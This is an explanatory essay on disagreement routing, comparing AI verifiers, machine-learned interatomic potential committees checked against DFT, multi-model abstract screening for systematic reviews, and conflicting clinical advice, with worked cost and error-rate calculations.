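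### Checking from memory

A model without a search tool can check a fact only against its memory. *Mind the Gap* (2024) tested whether models could improve their answers to 3,610 trivia questions by judging their own answers. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering by its own judgments added at most 0.3 percentage points. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model started at 9% and gained 17 points. The likely reason, according to Lu, Teehan and colleagues in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), is that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as answering the question.

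Models seem to need somewhat less exposure to a fact to recognize it than to recall it. In experiments by Davidson and colleagues, models learned to confirm an invented fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on basketball scores from around 2013. It was right about half the time when asked for a score, but when asked to check one, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

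Suppose two people disagree about the score of one of these games, and one of them is right. If GPT 5.4 checks each score separately and its two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, both in about 10%, and neither in about 18%. When it accepts only one score, that score is right 97% of the time. But more than a quarter of the disputes remain unsettled, and a box score would settle nearly all of them.

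Davidson and colleagues also compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash, which was more accurate overall on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. GPT 5.4 was right in about 15% of the disputes where at least one model was right. Someone who defaulted to Gemini's answer would therefore be wrong in at least 15% of disputes, so a lookup is worth doing if it costs less than 15% of the loss from an error. Agreement between the models didn't guarantee a correct answer either. On stock prices, where each model was right more than 90% of the time, both were wrong together more than twice as often as expected by chance.

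A stronger model still needs a source. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on claims from long answers. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% of the unsupported claims in a benchmark with human labels, and 69% in another.

### A cheap verifier and an expensive one

Once somebody has found a document, a model still has to decide whether it supports the claim. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) studied this step alone, using 495 claims that came with documents and human labels. It compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. Checking a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra.

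The main measure averages a model's accuracy on supported claims with its accuracy on unsupported claims, first within each of eleven datasets and then across them. Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, a difference well within random variation, but the two models made quite different errors. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims accepted, of 198 | 46 (23.2%) | 28 (14.1%) |
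| Supported claims rejected, of 297 | 54 (18.2%) | 79 (26.6%) |
| All errors, of 495 | 100 | 107 |

Suppose that accepting an unsupported claim costs $100, because a false statement reaches customers, and that rejecting a supported one costs $5 of an editor's time. Jev's errors would cost $4,870 and Astra's $3,195. If both kinds of error cost $5, Jev's would cost $500 and Astra's $535. Leaving aside the models' fees, Astra is cheaper whenever a false acceptance costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a false rejection. An accuracy score can't show this because it fixes the relative weight of the two errors.

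Do Rosario and Atef then combined the models, keeping Jev's verdict when its probability was close to 0 or 1 and sending the other claims, about 30%, to Astra. The combination cost $2.92 per thousand claims, 67% less than using Astra for everything, and scored 74.1%. But it accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra alone, because it kept most of Jev's verdicts.

Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random cost $2.81 and scored 73.4%, which this sample can't distinguish from either result. The saving therefore came from using Astra less often, and there is little evidence that Jev's probability picked the right claims to send. Compared with Jev alone, the combination cost 61 times as much for less than one point of accuracy. (Do Rosario leads a company that sells claim verification, where Atef also works. Their paper reports these unflattering comparisons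 prominently.)

Disagreement routing, by contrast, needs both models' verdicts on every claim, so it incurs the full cost of running Astra. It makes sense only if disputes are settled by something that costs even more, such as a person. The two models disagreed on 75 of the 495 claims. They were both wrong on 66 of the 420 where they agreed, so *p1*, the error rate on agreed claims, is 16%. With Jev's verdict as the default, *p2*, the error rate on disputed claims, is 45%. By the break-even rule, having a person check only the disputed claims is the best policy if each check costs between 16% and 45% of the loss from an error.

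The two models agreed in accepting 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, so settling every dispute correctly would lower the share accepted only from 14.1%, the rate for Astra alone, to 12.1%.

### SAFE and the crowd workers

The best-known comparison of automatic lookup with human fact-checkers is *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It introduced SAFE, which uses a language model to split an answer into claims, run several Google searches on each and decide whether the results support it. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for crowd workers, and agreed with them on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When Wei and colleagues re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76 of them.

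If that sample was typical, the crowd workers were wrong on about 21% of all the claims, not counting any errors they shared with SAFE.

The crowd workers were also at a disadvantage because FActScore, the earlier project that collected their labels, restricted them to preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the whole web. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't say who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, though the page on the film does. A checker that reads only the actor's page will mark a true claim about the director as unsupported.

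Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with three annotators per claim, who could use the internet. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of 786 claims. It now cost $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes per answer. Their own system agreed on 89.3%, cost $0.07 and took 7 minutes per answer. Their system first checks claims against a Wikipedia page and runs a single search only for those the page doesn't support. SAFE runs five searches per claim by default, and many of them return the same results.

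Later systems search even less. Zheng and colleagues counted 107 searches per answer for SAFE and about three for their own system. Their system groups related claims and searches only for groups that include a low-confidence claim. On their human-labeled benchmark, SAFE accepted 66% of unsupported claims and the new system accepted 36%.

A checker that accepts two-thirds of unsupported claims can still agree with people most of the time, because most claims in these answers are true. If 90% of claims are supported and a checker accepts all of those plus two-thirds of the others, it will be right 93% of the time. Agreement figures like 84.5% are therefore a poor measure of how well a system catches errors. They can also depend heavily on the instructions. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI judges with external tools matched the reference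 labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did. But changing only the prompt and answer format raised one GPT-4o judge's agreement from 63% to 78% without these tools.

### Missing records, copied sources and matters of judgment

A search can fail because the claim is false or because nobody has published the record. The system built by Zhao and colleagues counts any claim that fails both lookups as an error. This is reasonable for biographies of well-known people, but it can reject a true claim about a village school. If a search supports neither model's answer, the dispute is still open, and it would be a mistake to call both models wrong.

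Finding several sources helps only if they are independent. In 2008 a student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had invented. As *The New Yorker* reported in 2014, British newspapers and a university press book later used the name, and the Wikipedia article then cited one of the newspapers as evidence for it.

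If three sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and they err independently, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, the chance is one in ten. Tracing a claim to its earliest source and judging that source avoids this problem, but takes longer than reading the first search result. It may also get harder, because search-based systems increasingly draw on text that language models wrote, as Davidson and colleagues note. Two models could then agree on an error, and a search could appear to confirm it by finding a page that a third model wrote.

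Other claims need interpretation before anyone can look them up. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the example "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression." One reader might call this unverifiable because it doesn't name the study, and another might call it false because no single study could prove that. Benchmarks for testing fact-checkers also contain ambiguous claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reviewed suspicious examples by hand and attributed 159 to ambiguity and 68 to mistakes by the model under test.

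Comments on scientific papers show that looking up the source can leave much of a dispute unsettled. *PremiseCheck* (2026) examines 178 peer reviewers' comments that experts had judged incorrect. GPT-5.5 classified 65 of them as factual errors, 92 as errors of judgment and 21 as unclear. When two people classified the same comments, they both called the error factual in only 47 cases. Opening the paper can settle whether it reports a control experiment, but not whether that experiment was good enough, and two reviewers may cite the same page to support opposite views.

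## Molecular simulation: an expensive calculation run only where models disagree

To simulate a molecule, a computer works out the force on each atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats, often millions of times. The forces depend on the energy of the arrangement of atoms, and calculating that energy accurately requires quantum mechanics. The usual method is density functional theory (DFT), which can take hours for one arrangement. A machine-learned model trained on DFT results can estimate the energy in a fraction of a second, but the estimate may be far off if the arrangement is unlike those in the training data.

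When several models predict different energies, a DFT calculation shows which is closest. The calculation takes a lot of computing time but is mechanical, because the types and positions of the atoms, together with the DFT settings, define the question completely.

### Five predictions for one molecule

Chemists use a version of query by committee. They train several models, typically three to eight, on a small set of DFT results. They generate new arrangements of atoms, often by running a short simulation with the models themselves, and measure how much the models' predictions differ. They run DFT on the arrangements where the predictions differ by more than a set threshold, add the results to the training data, retrain the models and repeat the process.

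In *Less is more*, Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2018) used a committee of five models. They divided the standard deviation of the five predicted energies by the square root of the number of atoms, and ran DFT if the result was above 0.23 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Dividing by the square root makes molecules of different sizes comparable, because errors for individual atoms partly cancel in the total.

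For a molecule with 16 atoms, the standard deviation has to exceed 4 × 0.23 = 0.92 kcal/mol. Predictions of 10, 10.5, 11, 11.5 and 12 have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the models agree closely enough. Predictions of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have one of about 1.4, so the molecule goes to DFT. (For scale, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in the energy barrier of a reaction changes its predicted rate at room temperature about tenfold.)

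Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, distinguish two ways of organizing the loop. In one, researchers score a large pool of arrangements and send a batch to DFT, purely to improve the training data. In the other, a running simulation pauses for DFT when the uncertainty is too high and otherwise continues with the model's forces. The second is disagreement routing in the full sense, because the simulation uses the unchecked answers. An error that the models share is especially damaging there because it moves the atoms to the wrong places, and every later step starts from those places.

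### What the first large committee saved

To choose their threshold, Smith and colleagues used molecules whose DFT energies they already knew. They counted a structure as having a large error if the largest of the five models' errors, again divided by the square root of the number of atoms, was more than 1.5 kcal/mol. Of the test structures, 26% had large errors. The 0.23 threshold flagged 58% of the test structures, including 98% of those with large errors, but only 44% of the flagged structures had large errors.

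These figures imply that about 1% of the unflagged structures had large errors. By the break-even rule, checking only the flagged structures would be the best policy if a DFT calculation cost between 1% and 44% of the loss from a large error, an unusually wide range. This range makes flagging look somewhat better than it is, because Smith and colleagues picked the threshold on the same data, and because a wide spread guarantees that at least one of the five models is far from the truth. The error of the committee's average is a fairer test, and it was typically 7.4 kcal/mol for flagged structures and 1.5 kcal/mol for the others.

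The researchers then ran 37 rounds of the loop. Their earlier model, ANI-1, was trained on 22 million structures chosen without regard to disagreement. A committee of models trained on 1.8 million structures matched or beat it on most measures. The final model used 5.5 million structures, a quarter as many as ANI-1, and they reported that it was five times as accurate on a new set of six benchmarks. Averaging the committee's five predictions also reduced the typical energy error by 17%, so the extra models improved accuracy as well as revealing disagreements.

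The result is impressive, but not all of the gain came from running calculations where the models disagreed. Partway through, Smith and colleagues added new kinds of molecules, including amino acids and pairs of molecules, and errors on the related benchmarks dropped sharply. They also used five of the six benchmarks to monitor progress. The comparison with 1.8 million structures is cleaner, though it sets a selected sample against a much larger, partly redundant one rather than a random sample of the same size. The loop also started from a reduced version of ANI-1's data, which had already been calculated.

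### Fractions of a second against CPU-hours

DFT often takes 10 to 1,000 CPU-hours per structure, according to *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (Khan, D'Souza and Choyal, 2026). Small organic molecules like Smith's take much less. Chepkasov and colleagues give times for two kinds of machine-learned model, and the table shows those times converted to a structure of 100 atoms.

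| Method | Time for one structure |
|---|---|
| Simple model stored as a table | 0.0006 seconds |
| Slower, more elaborate model | about 10 seconds |
| DFT | 10 to 1,000 CPU-hours |

Suppose a team has 100,000 candidate structures and DFT takes 10 CPU-hours for each, or a million CPU-hours in total. Five of the slower models need about 1,400 hours to make all their predictions. If the models disagree on 58% of the structures, as Smith's first committee did, running DFT on those alone takes 580,000 CPU-hours. That saves 420,000 CPU-hours of DFT, and the saving should grow as the models learn and disagree less often. Disagreement routing suits this field so well because comparing the models takes almost no time next to a DFT calculation, which a computer can run at any time of day.

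Retraining also takes time. Smith and colleagues needed 40 minutes per million structures to train one network on one graphics processor, so training five on the final data would take about 18 hours. With enough computers running DFT in parallel, retraining was the slowest part of the loop, so they collected tens of thousands of disputed structures before each retraining, although some were probably redundant.

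Models can still disagree on more structures than the computing budget allows. *MP-ALOE* (2025), a project to build a general dataset of materials, used disagreement among three models to select structures after its first round, and a single cycle yielded roughly 500,000. At 10 CPU-hours each, these would take five million CPU-hours. The project applied a second selection step to reduce the number.

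Running DFT at the right moments can help far more than running it often. In one study that Chepkasov and colleagues describe, a simulation of molten lithium ran for half a microsecond without failing and needed only about 50 extra DFT calculations. These were triggered by a measure of how far an arrangement of atoms lay outside the training data, rather than by disagreement within a committee of models. A version that ran DFT every 100 steps used 1,500 extra calculations and still failed after 150 picoseconds, less than 1/3,000 of the first simulation's length.

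### Confidently wrong about diamond

Recent tests are less favourable to committees. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026), Mehdi, Cho and Isayev trained four copies of a newer model and compared the spread of their predictions with the actual error on 3.76 million molecules. Ranking the molecules by spread and by error gave a correlation of only 0.229, where 1 would be a perfect match. They called a prediction unreliable if its error was above 1.64 kcal/mol, which was true of 40% of the molecules. Flagging the half with the widest spread as unreliable classified 57.6% of the molecules correctly, while calling every prediction reliable would have been right for 60%.

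That accuracy implies that about 48% of the flagged half were unreliable, compared with 32% of the other half. Checking only the flagged half is therefore the best policy only if a DFT calculation costs between 32% and 48% as much as a bad prediction.

The contrast with Smith's 1% and 44% probably has a lot to do with the test molecules. Smith's first committee had trained on molecules with up to six atoms other than hydrogen and faced molecules with seven to nine, so much of the test was unfamiliar. Spread is good at exposing that kind of ignorance. The newer models had wider training and made many of their errors together, which Mehdi and colleagues attribute to their common training data. (They were promoting a rival method, a small classifier that reads the internal state of a single model. It was right for 71.6% of molecules.)

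The models in a committee can also agree more closely as their predictions get worse. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained models on several forms of carbon, including diamond. They used four methods to make the models differ, with 100 models in each committee. Then they stretched and compressed the crystals by up to 10% and compared the models' predictions with DFT.

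For diamond, most of the DFT values were more than one standard deviation from the committee's average. In the DFT calculations, the energy rose as the crystal stretched, while the models predicted it would level off. Under extreme compression, the models' predictions drew closer together even as their error grew. The training data contained hundreds of diamond structures, but almost none resembled the strained ones. Kurniawan and colleagues tested one explanation, that a part of the network reaches its maximum output far from familiar data, but it accounted for only some of the results. They found that the spread of the models' predictions was a reasonable guide to their error within the range of the training data.

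Better-built committees may avoid some of this overconfidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes a 500-member committee designed to account for the inability of any model of the chosen form to fit the data exactly. The true energy fell outside the range of the members' predictions in only 2.1% of cases, and the true force in 3.3%. This is an easier standard than one standard deviation, since 500 models can produce a wide range of predictions, but it shows that overconfidence isn't inevitable.

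### When a random choice does as well

Khan and colleagues tested whether choosing training structures by model disagreement works better than choosing them at random when predicting the energies of crystals. They trained five small networks on 30 structures, then added 15 at a time until they had 105. Adding the structures the networks disagreed on most gave an average error 6% higher than random choice for carbon and 8% higher for iron. For silicon and a group of titanium oxides, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is weak because they ran each method only five times and gave the models 17 summary features of each crystal, not the positions of its atoms.

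Such results may arise because the models disagree about the 15 most disputed structures for the same reason, so the team runs 15 calculations and learns little more than it would from one. Those structures may also be arrangements of atoms that no real simulation would reach. Choosing 15 structures that differed from one another worked better for the titanium oxides, where it lowered the error by 10.9% compared with random choice.

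In *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs*, Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for chemical reactions. Selecting training data by similarity measures taken from inside one pretrained model worked better than selecting it by committee or at random. Their three committee members all started from the same pretrained model, which limits how much they can disagree, but committees trained from scratch did about as poorly. Training several large models independently would cost far more, so this problem will probably get worse as the models grow.

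These comparisons measure which structures are best to learn from. Disagreement routing is easier, because disputed predictions only have to be wrong more often than agreed ones. A committee could therefore choose worse training data than random sampling does and still be useful for deciding which predictions to check. Active selection has also done better in the wider literature than in these studies. Chepkasov and colleagues surveyed more than seventy papers and found that it often cut the number of DFT calculations about tenfold for models of a single material, though they also cite a case in which random sampling worked better.

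It is sensible to test the committee first on a sample with known answers. *Distilling an atomistic foundation model is all you need* (2026) describes such a test, using models from different families, whose errors are less likely to coincide. The project checked on a pilot set whether disagreement between the models identified the predictions with the largest errors, before using it to decide which predictions needed a DFT correction.

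### The reference is also an approximation

Repeating a DFT calculation with the same settings should give almost exactly the same energy, so the verdict error measured against DFT itself is close to zero. But DFT approximates how electrons interact, and different versions of it use different approximations.

In silver iodide above about 420 K, silver ions move easily through the crystal, at a rate that depends on the energy barrier they have to cross. Chepkasov and colleagues report a barrier of 0.107 electronvolts from a machine-learned model, 0.114 from the quantum-mechanical simulation it was meant to imitate, and 0.093 from experiment. The simulation differed from experiment by three times as much as it differed from the model, so retraining the model to match the simulation perfectly would have moved its answer further from experiment. At 500 K, with everything else equal, the gap between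 0.114 and 0.093 would change the rate of movement by a factor of about 1.6.

A committee can't detect errors in the reference method its members learned from. *More converged, less accurate?* (2026) describes committees trained to simulate water, each on one of four reference methods. Members of a committee disagreed by very similar amounts whichever method they had learned. Their agreement showed that they had learned the method well, but not which method best described real water.

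Methods more accurate than ordinary DFT need much more computation, so one approach is to use DFT to choose where to run them. In *Machine learning potentials from transfer learning of periodic correlated electronic structure methods* (2022), a committee of eight models chose 200 arrangements of water molecules with the help of DFT, and the researchers ran the more accurate methods only on a set chosen this way. The final reference results were better, but there were only a few hundred of them.

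### Seventeen days in a robotic laboratory

Even a perfect energy calculation doesn't show that a material can be made. To find out, someone has to buy the ingredients, heat them, wait, and identify the product. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, does this automatically. It chooses targets that DFT predicts to be stable, takes recipes from published papers, and revises those that fail. Chepkasov and colleagues report that it carried out 355 syntheses in 17 days and made 41 of 58 target compounds.

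That is about 21 syntheses a day, six for each target, and one reported success every ten hours. These figures exclude the cost of building the laboratory and the work of preparing the targets. The syntheses also didn't settle all 58 predictions. The 17 compounds that weren't made could still be stable, because a failed synthesis may only mean that the recipe was wrong.

In 2024 a group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave disputed the successes, arguing that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none of the materials was new. An experiment is closer to the truth than a DFT calculation, but someone still has to interpret the result, and that can be the least reliable step.

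Experiments also change which disagreements are worth settling. DFT results are useful as training data even when the molecule is worthless. But a laboratory test uses up materials and days of equipment time, so it isn't worth running one to find out whether a candidate is bad or terrible. Researchers therefore usually favour candidates that might be very good, and uncertainty matters mainly because it means a candidate could be better than predicted.

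Waiting also becomes harder to avoid. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a battery electrolyte project that searched a million candidates with about 70 real tests, in seven rounds of roughly ten, and found four promising new solvents. Each test meant obtaining a solvent, building a battery and charging it up to the 20th cycle. If each round took three weeks, the project would need about five months. Testing all 70 at once would take three weeks, but then earlier results couldn't guide the choice of later candidates.

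## Screening medical literature: one routing rule tried on five reviews

A systematic review tries to gather every relevant study on a question, such as whether a drug slows liver disease. Reviewers search several databases with broad terms, so most of the records they retrieve are irrelevant. In the first pass, called abstract screening, someone reads each title and abstract and decides whether the full paper is worth reading. *Semi-automated screening of biomedical citations for systematic reviews* (2010) reports that reviewers usually screen 2,000 to 5,000 records. Of these, they read 200 to 500 in full and include a few dozen at most in the review.

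The criteria are short and typically name the patients, treatment, comparison, outcomes and eligible types of study. Two people normally apply them separately to every record, and a third often settles their disagreements. Reviewers were therefore using a form of disagreement routing long before AI models could do the first two readings.

### Forty-five seconds per record

Kwok, Wallbank and colleagues (2026), in *Automated approaches to identifying clinical trials based on title and abstract*, recorded how long screening took for a database of physiotherapy trials. The first two readings of 10,793 records took 125.5 hours in all, and settling the 1,090 disagreements took another 10. The whole process averaged about 45 seconds per record, and settling each disagreement took about 33 seconds.

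Published screening speeds vary widely. *Reducing waste in collection of quality-of-life data through better reporting* quotes the Cochrane Handbook's figure of 120 records an hour for one reader and a survey with a median of 308. In the randomized comparison in *Citation screening in systematic reviews*, Devane, Clarke and colleagues measured 120 minutes per 100 records across both reviewers. Hard records also take much longer than easy ones. *Applying machine classifiers to update searches* reports an average of 7 seconds for records its software rated least relevant and more than 200 seconds for those rated most relevant, though it timed only five records at each level.

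Wrongly keeping a record and wrongly excluding one have different consequences. If a reviewer wrongly keeps a record, somebody has to fetch and read the paper, which takes roughly 5 to 9 minutes at the speeds in *Reducing waste*. If a reviewer wrongly excludes one, nobody looks at it again and the study is missing from the review. Agreed exclusions and agreed keeps therefore need separate error rates.

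### Three models and 26,778 records

Witkowski, Martin and colleagues at Crystallise, a British company that conducts literature reviews, tested disagreement routing on five real reviews. They describe the test in *Multi-AI Model Triage in Literature Reviews Concentrates Human Review*, an abstract for the ISPOR Europe conference in November 2026. Three models screened 26,778 records. Records that all three excluded were dropped, records that all three kept went on to a full reading, and the rest went to a person.

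The rule automatically resolved between 48% and 79% of the records, depending on the review. Two measures of its safety are recall, the share of relevant records that the whole procedure keeps, and exclusion precision, the share of automatically excluded records that people had also excluded. An exclusion precision of 0.99 means that one automatic exclusion in 100 was a mistake.

| Review | Resolved automatically | Exclusion precision | Recall |
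|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments for chronic liver disease, and cancer treatments in everyday practice | 57–62% | 0.99–1.00 | at least 0.99 |
| Burden of rare infections | 32% excluded, share kept not stated | 0.94 | not stated |
| Genomic tests in cancer | mostly keeps | 0.62 | not stated |

The two reviews in the first row had well-specified criteria, and the others were broader. (The fifth review, on diagnostic tests for rare genetic diseases, has no separate figures for this test.)

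In the review of genomic tests, people had kept 38% of the records that the models unanimously excluded. By the break-even rule, it makes sense to leave those exclusions unchecked only if checking a record costs more than 38% of the loss from missing a study. That is hard to imagine when a check takes 45 seconds.

The rule probably did less damage than this suggests. One of the three models alone kept 94.1% of the relevant records in this review. If 57% of the records were relevant, the highest rate among the five reviews, that model wrongly excluded about 34 of every 1,000 records. The three together can't have wrongly excluded more than that, assuming both tests used the same answers. At a precision of 0.62, they excluded at most about 90 records in 1,000. The rule lost few studies because it excluded few records, and most of the records it resolved still needed a full reading.

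A high share of relevant records also lowers exclusion precision by itself. If the models unanimously exclude half of the irrelevant records and 2% of the relevant ones, precision is 0.995 when 12% of records are relevant and 0.95 when 57% are. That is still far above 0.62, so the broader criteria probably account for much of the remaining drop.

All these findings come from a short conference abstract by a company with an interest in the outcome. The models were also small. Two had about 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the one described as a "frontier model" was GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its family.

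The study also treated human decisions as correct. *Cloud-Based Large Language Models to Screen Abstracts for Targeted Literature Reviews*, a companion abstract by Martin, Witkowski and colleagues, reports how many human decisions changed after reviewers rechecked records with extreme AI scores. The share ranged from 0.4% to 22.1%, with the highest figure in a review of cancer treatments in everyday practice, apparently one of the two reviews with nearly perfect results. If Witkowski and colleagues used the original labels, many of those labels may have been wrong. If they used the corrected ones, an AI model had helped to choose which labels people reconsidered, which could make the models look more accurate than they are.

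### When the second model repeats the first one's mistakes

Witkowski and colleagues also tried a simpler safeguard. GPT-5 nano screened every record, then a small model checked only those that GPT-5 nano had excluded. In reviews where the two models made different mistakes, the second recovered 60–75% of the relevant studies that the first had missed. Recall rose from 0.963 to 0.989 in the liver review and from 0.941 to 0.973 in the review of genomic tests. The second increase implies a recovery of only about 54%, and the abstract doesn't explain the discrepancy. In other reviews, the small model usually repeated GPT-5 nano's mistakes and recovered just 5–26% of the missed studies.

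In the liver review, the cross-check reduced the number of missed records from 37 to 11 per 1,000 relevant records. If it had recovered only 5% of the missed records, the number would have fallen only to 35. Telling these two cases apart would require an audit of the records that the models agreed to exclude.

The task, the settler and the rule were the same in all five reviews, but the results ranged from excellent to poor. Vague criteria and overlapping errors seem to be partly separate problems. The review of genomic tests had the worst exclusion precision, but a second model still caught about half of the first model's misses.

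### What clear criteria change

In *Accuracy of Cloud-Based Large Language Models to Screen Abstracts*, Martin, Witkowski and colleagues had GPT-5 nano score each abstract five times and averaged the scores. For the liver and cancer treatment reviews, a cut-off on that average reduced human screening by 40–43% and kept at least 95% of relevant records. No cut-off was safe for the broad reviews. Martin and colleagues attribute this to questions that don't fit a single set of criteria and to facts that abstracts leave out.

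If a review needs hospital costs and the abstract doesn't mention them, neither a third model nor a person can settle the disagreement from the abstract. Somebody has to open the paper, which takes minutes instead of seconds.

Clearer criteria also help the people who settle the models' disagreements. In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) had three people screen 249 records. Their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They discussed their differences, refined the criteria and trained further, then screened another 222 records and reached 0.82. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or an easier batch, but without that improvement, the people settling the models' disagreements would have applied different rules.

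Even small models can work well when the question is sharply defined. In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier and colleagues asked several small models whether an abstract described a drug treatment or something else, and how many people took part in the study. They accepted answers based on agreement between the models, which gave more than 95% accuracy, and flagged uncertain cases for people to check.

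A review of what gaze means in social interaction is at the other extreme. A paper may track people's eyes without discussing what their gaze means. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared people and models on 1,131 of the review's records. The single human reviewer, the team of four assistants and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82–83% of the 316 records known to be eligible.

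The two GPT-5.4 runs with the same instructions disagreed on 94 records, 29 of them eligible. If a perfect reader had settled all 94, recall would have risen only to about 87%, because both runs had excluded the same 40 or so eligible records. The true figure may be lower, since nobody established whether the records that never reached a full reading were eligible.

### The price of missing nothing

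Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues tested a cautious variant of routing in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025). They ran pairs of models on 119,695 records from 23 Cochrane reviews and excluded a record only if both models excluded it. The records included 271 eligible studies.

The best pair that missed no studies saved people from reading 41.8% of the records. However, one of its models, GPT-3.5 with instructions strongly favouring inclusion, missed none by itself, and the other model could only add records for people to read. A more selective pair, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saved people from reading 94.3% of the records but missed 17 studies.

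Choosing the safer pair would mean reading almost 63,000 more records to find those 17 studies. At 45 seconds per record, that is about 46 hours for each study found. This may be justified in a small review, where a missing study could change the conclusion, but it is harder to justify for one more minor trial among fifty. Human reviewers also miss studies. Sanghera and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a single reviewer finds 87% of eligible records and two find 97%, compared with 93.7% for the selective pair.

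Hilkenmeier and colleagues used the same rule as the Crystallise study, with three older models from different companies. Across six datasets, the models agreed on 57% to 85% of records, and among those they missed 0% to 15% of the relevant ones. The researchers' workflow includes a test on records that people have already screened, and teams that get poor results on it return to ordinary screening. The dataset with 57% agreement would have failed that test.

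In their own review, human readers would have kept two of the 1,770 records that all three models excluded. Finding each one would have taken 885 checks on average, or about 11 hours at Kwok's pace, although two cases are too few for a reliable rate. The models were wrong much more often when they all kept a record, with 44 mistakes among 279. But wrongly keeping a record wastes only a few minutes, and abstracts that look relevant are slow to screen, so it is probably right to leave these unchecked too.

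The team reports 1,458 human classifications instead of 5,028, a reduction of 71%. The lower figure includes only two readings for each of the 471 records used to prepare and test the method, although three people read each one. Counting all three gives 1,929 readings, a reduction of 62%, not including any time spent in meetings.

How many studies a model misses also depends on whether it is compared with people's decisions at title and abstract screening or with their decisions after full reading. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) let three small models vote on records from three reviews. With the middle of three cut-offs, the vote saved 66–91% of the screening and kept more than 90% of the records that people had kept at this stage. It kept every study that people included after reading the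 full text, so the records it missed were all ones that people later rejected.

Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026), in *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*, compared several ways of combining cheap models. According to Figalová and colleagues' summary, averaging the models' independent scores worked well, but the more elaborate methods, debate and having a model settle disputes, didn't consistently help.

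### Hours saved on 10,000 records

At the pace Kwok and colleagues measured, screening 10,000 records takes about 126 hours, including the third person's time. In Crystallise's two well-specified reviews, the rule resolved about 60% of records. At that rate, about 4,000 of the 10,000 would be left to screen. If each takes the average time, they would take about 50 hours, so the rule would save about 75 hours.

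But models probably agree most often on the easy records. If disputed records take twice the average time, all 4,000 need 100 hours and the saving falls to 25 hours. That assumption is quite plausible, because it leaves each reader about 7.5 seconds for an easy record, close to the 7 seconds measured for the least relevant ones. In a companion abstract, Martin and colleagues put the saving from their single-model cut-off at 17 to 49 hours per project.

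The team also has to check whether the rule is safe for its particular review. It can do this by having people screen a random tenth of the records first, which reduces the time saved by about a tenth, to 68 hours in the first case and 23 in the second.

Computing costs can be negligible or significant. Sciurti and colleagues paid at most $1.93 per review to run GPT-4o mini, and their largest review had 21,116 records. Hilkenmeier and colleagues paid about $100 to run three models on 2,043 records. At that rate, 10,000 records would cost roughly $500. If the rule saves only 23 hours, that is more than $20 per hour saved.

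Some records never reach the models. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, had two models screen abstracts independently and sent their disagreements to people. Of its 1,484 combined records, 602 had no abstract and took a separate route.

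## Clinical and business advice: experts who disagree with one another

Two people who disagree about whether to keep an abstract can check the review's criteria. No similar criteria, test, proof or published record can settle whether a patient should start a drug or a company should enter a new country, so the decision usually goes to someone with long experience of similar cases. But experienced people often give different advice, and the sensible way to resolve the difference depends on why they disagree.

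### Should a man of 75 take a blood thinner?

Suppose a man of 75 with an irregular heartbeat asks two models whether he should take a blood thinner, which would lower his risk of a stroke but raise his risk of serious bleeding. The models give opposite answers. He asks two doctors, and they disagree too.

The doctors may disagree because they lack a fact. If the patient didn't mention that he had a bleeding ulcer last year, one doctor may have assumed that his stomach is healthy while the other allowed for the possibility that it isn't. They can find out in a minute by asking him, whereas consulting more doctors would only add more assumptions.

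Or one doctor may know less than the other. She may believe that aspirin would protect him nearly as well, although trials have found it much less effective. Consulting more doctors does help in this case, as long as most of them don't share the mistake.

The doctors may also agree on every fact but weigh them differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drug would prevent three strokes and cause two serious bleeds among 100 men like him. Taking it is then the better choice if he thinks a stroke is more than two-thirds as bad as a bleed. Most people probably would think so, but a man whose brother died of a bleed might not. Asking more cardiologists could improve the two estimates, but it wouldn't tell him how much he fears each outcome.

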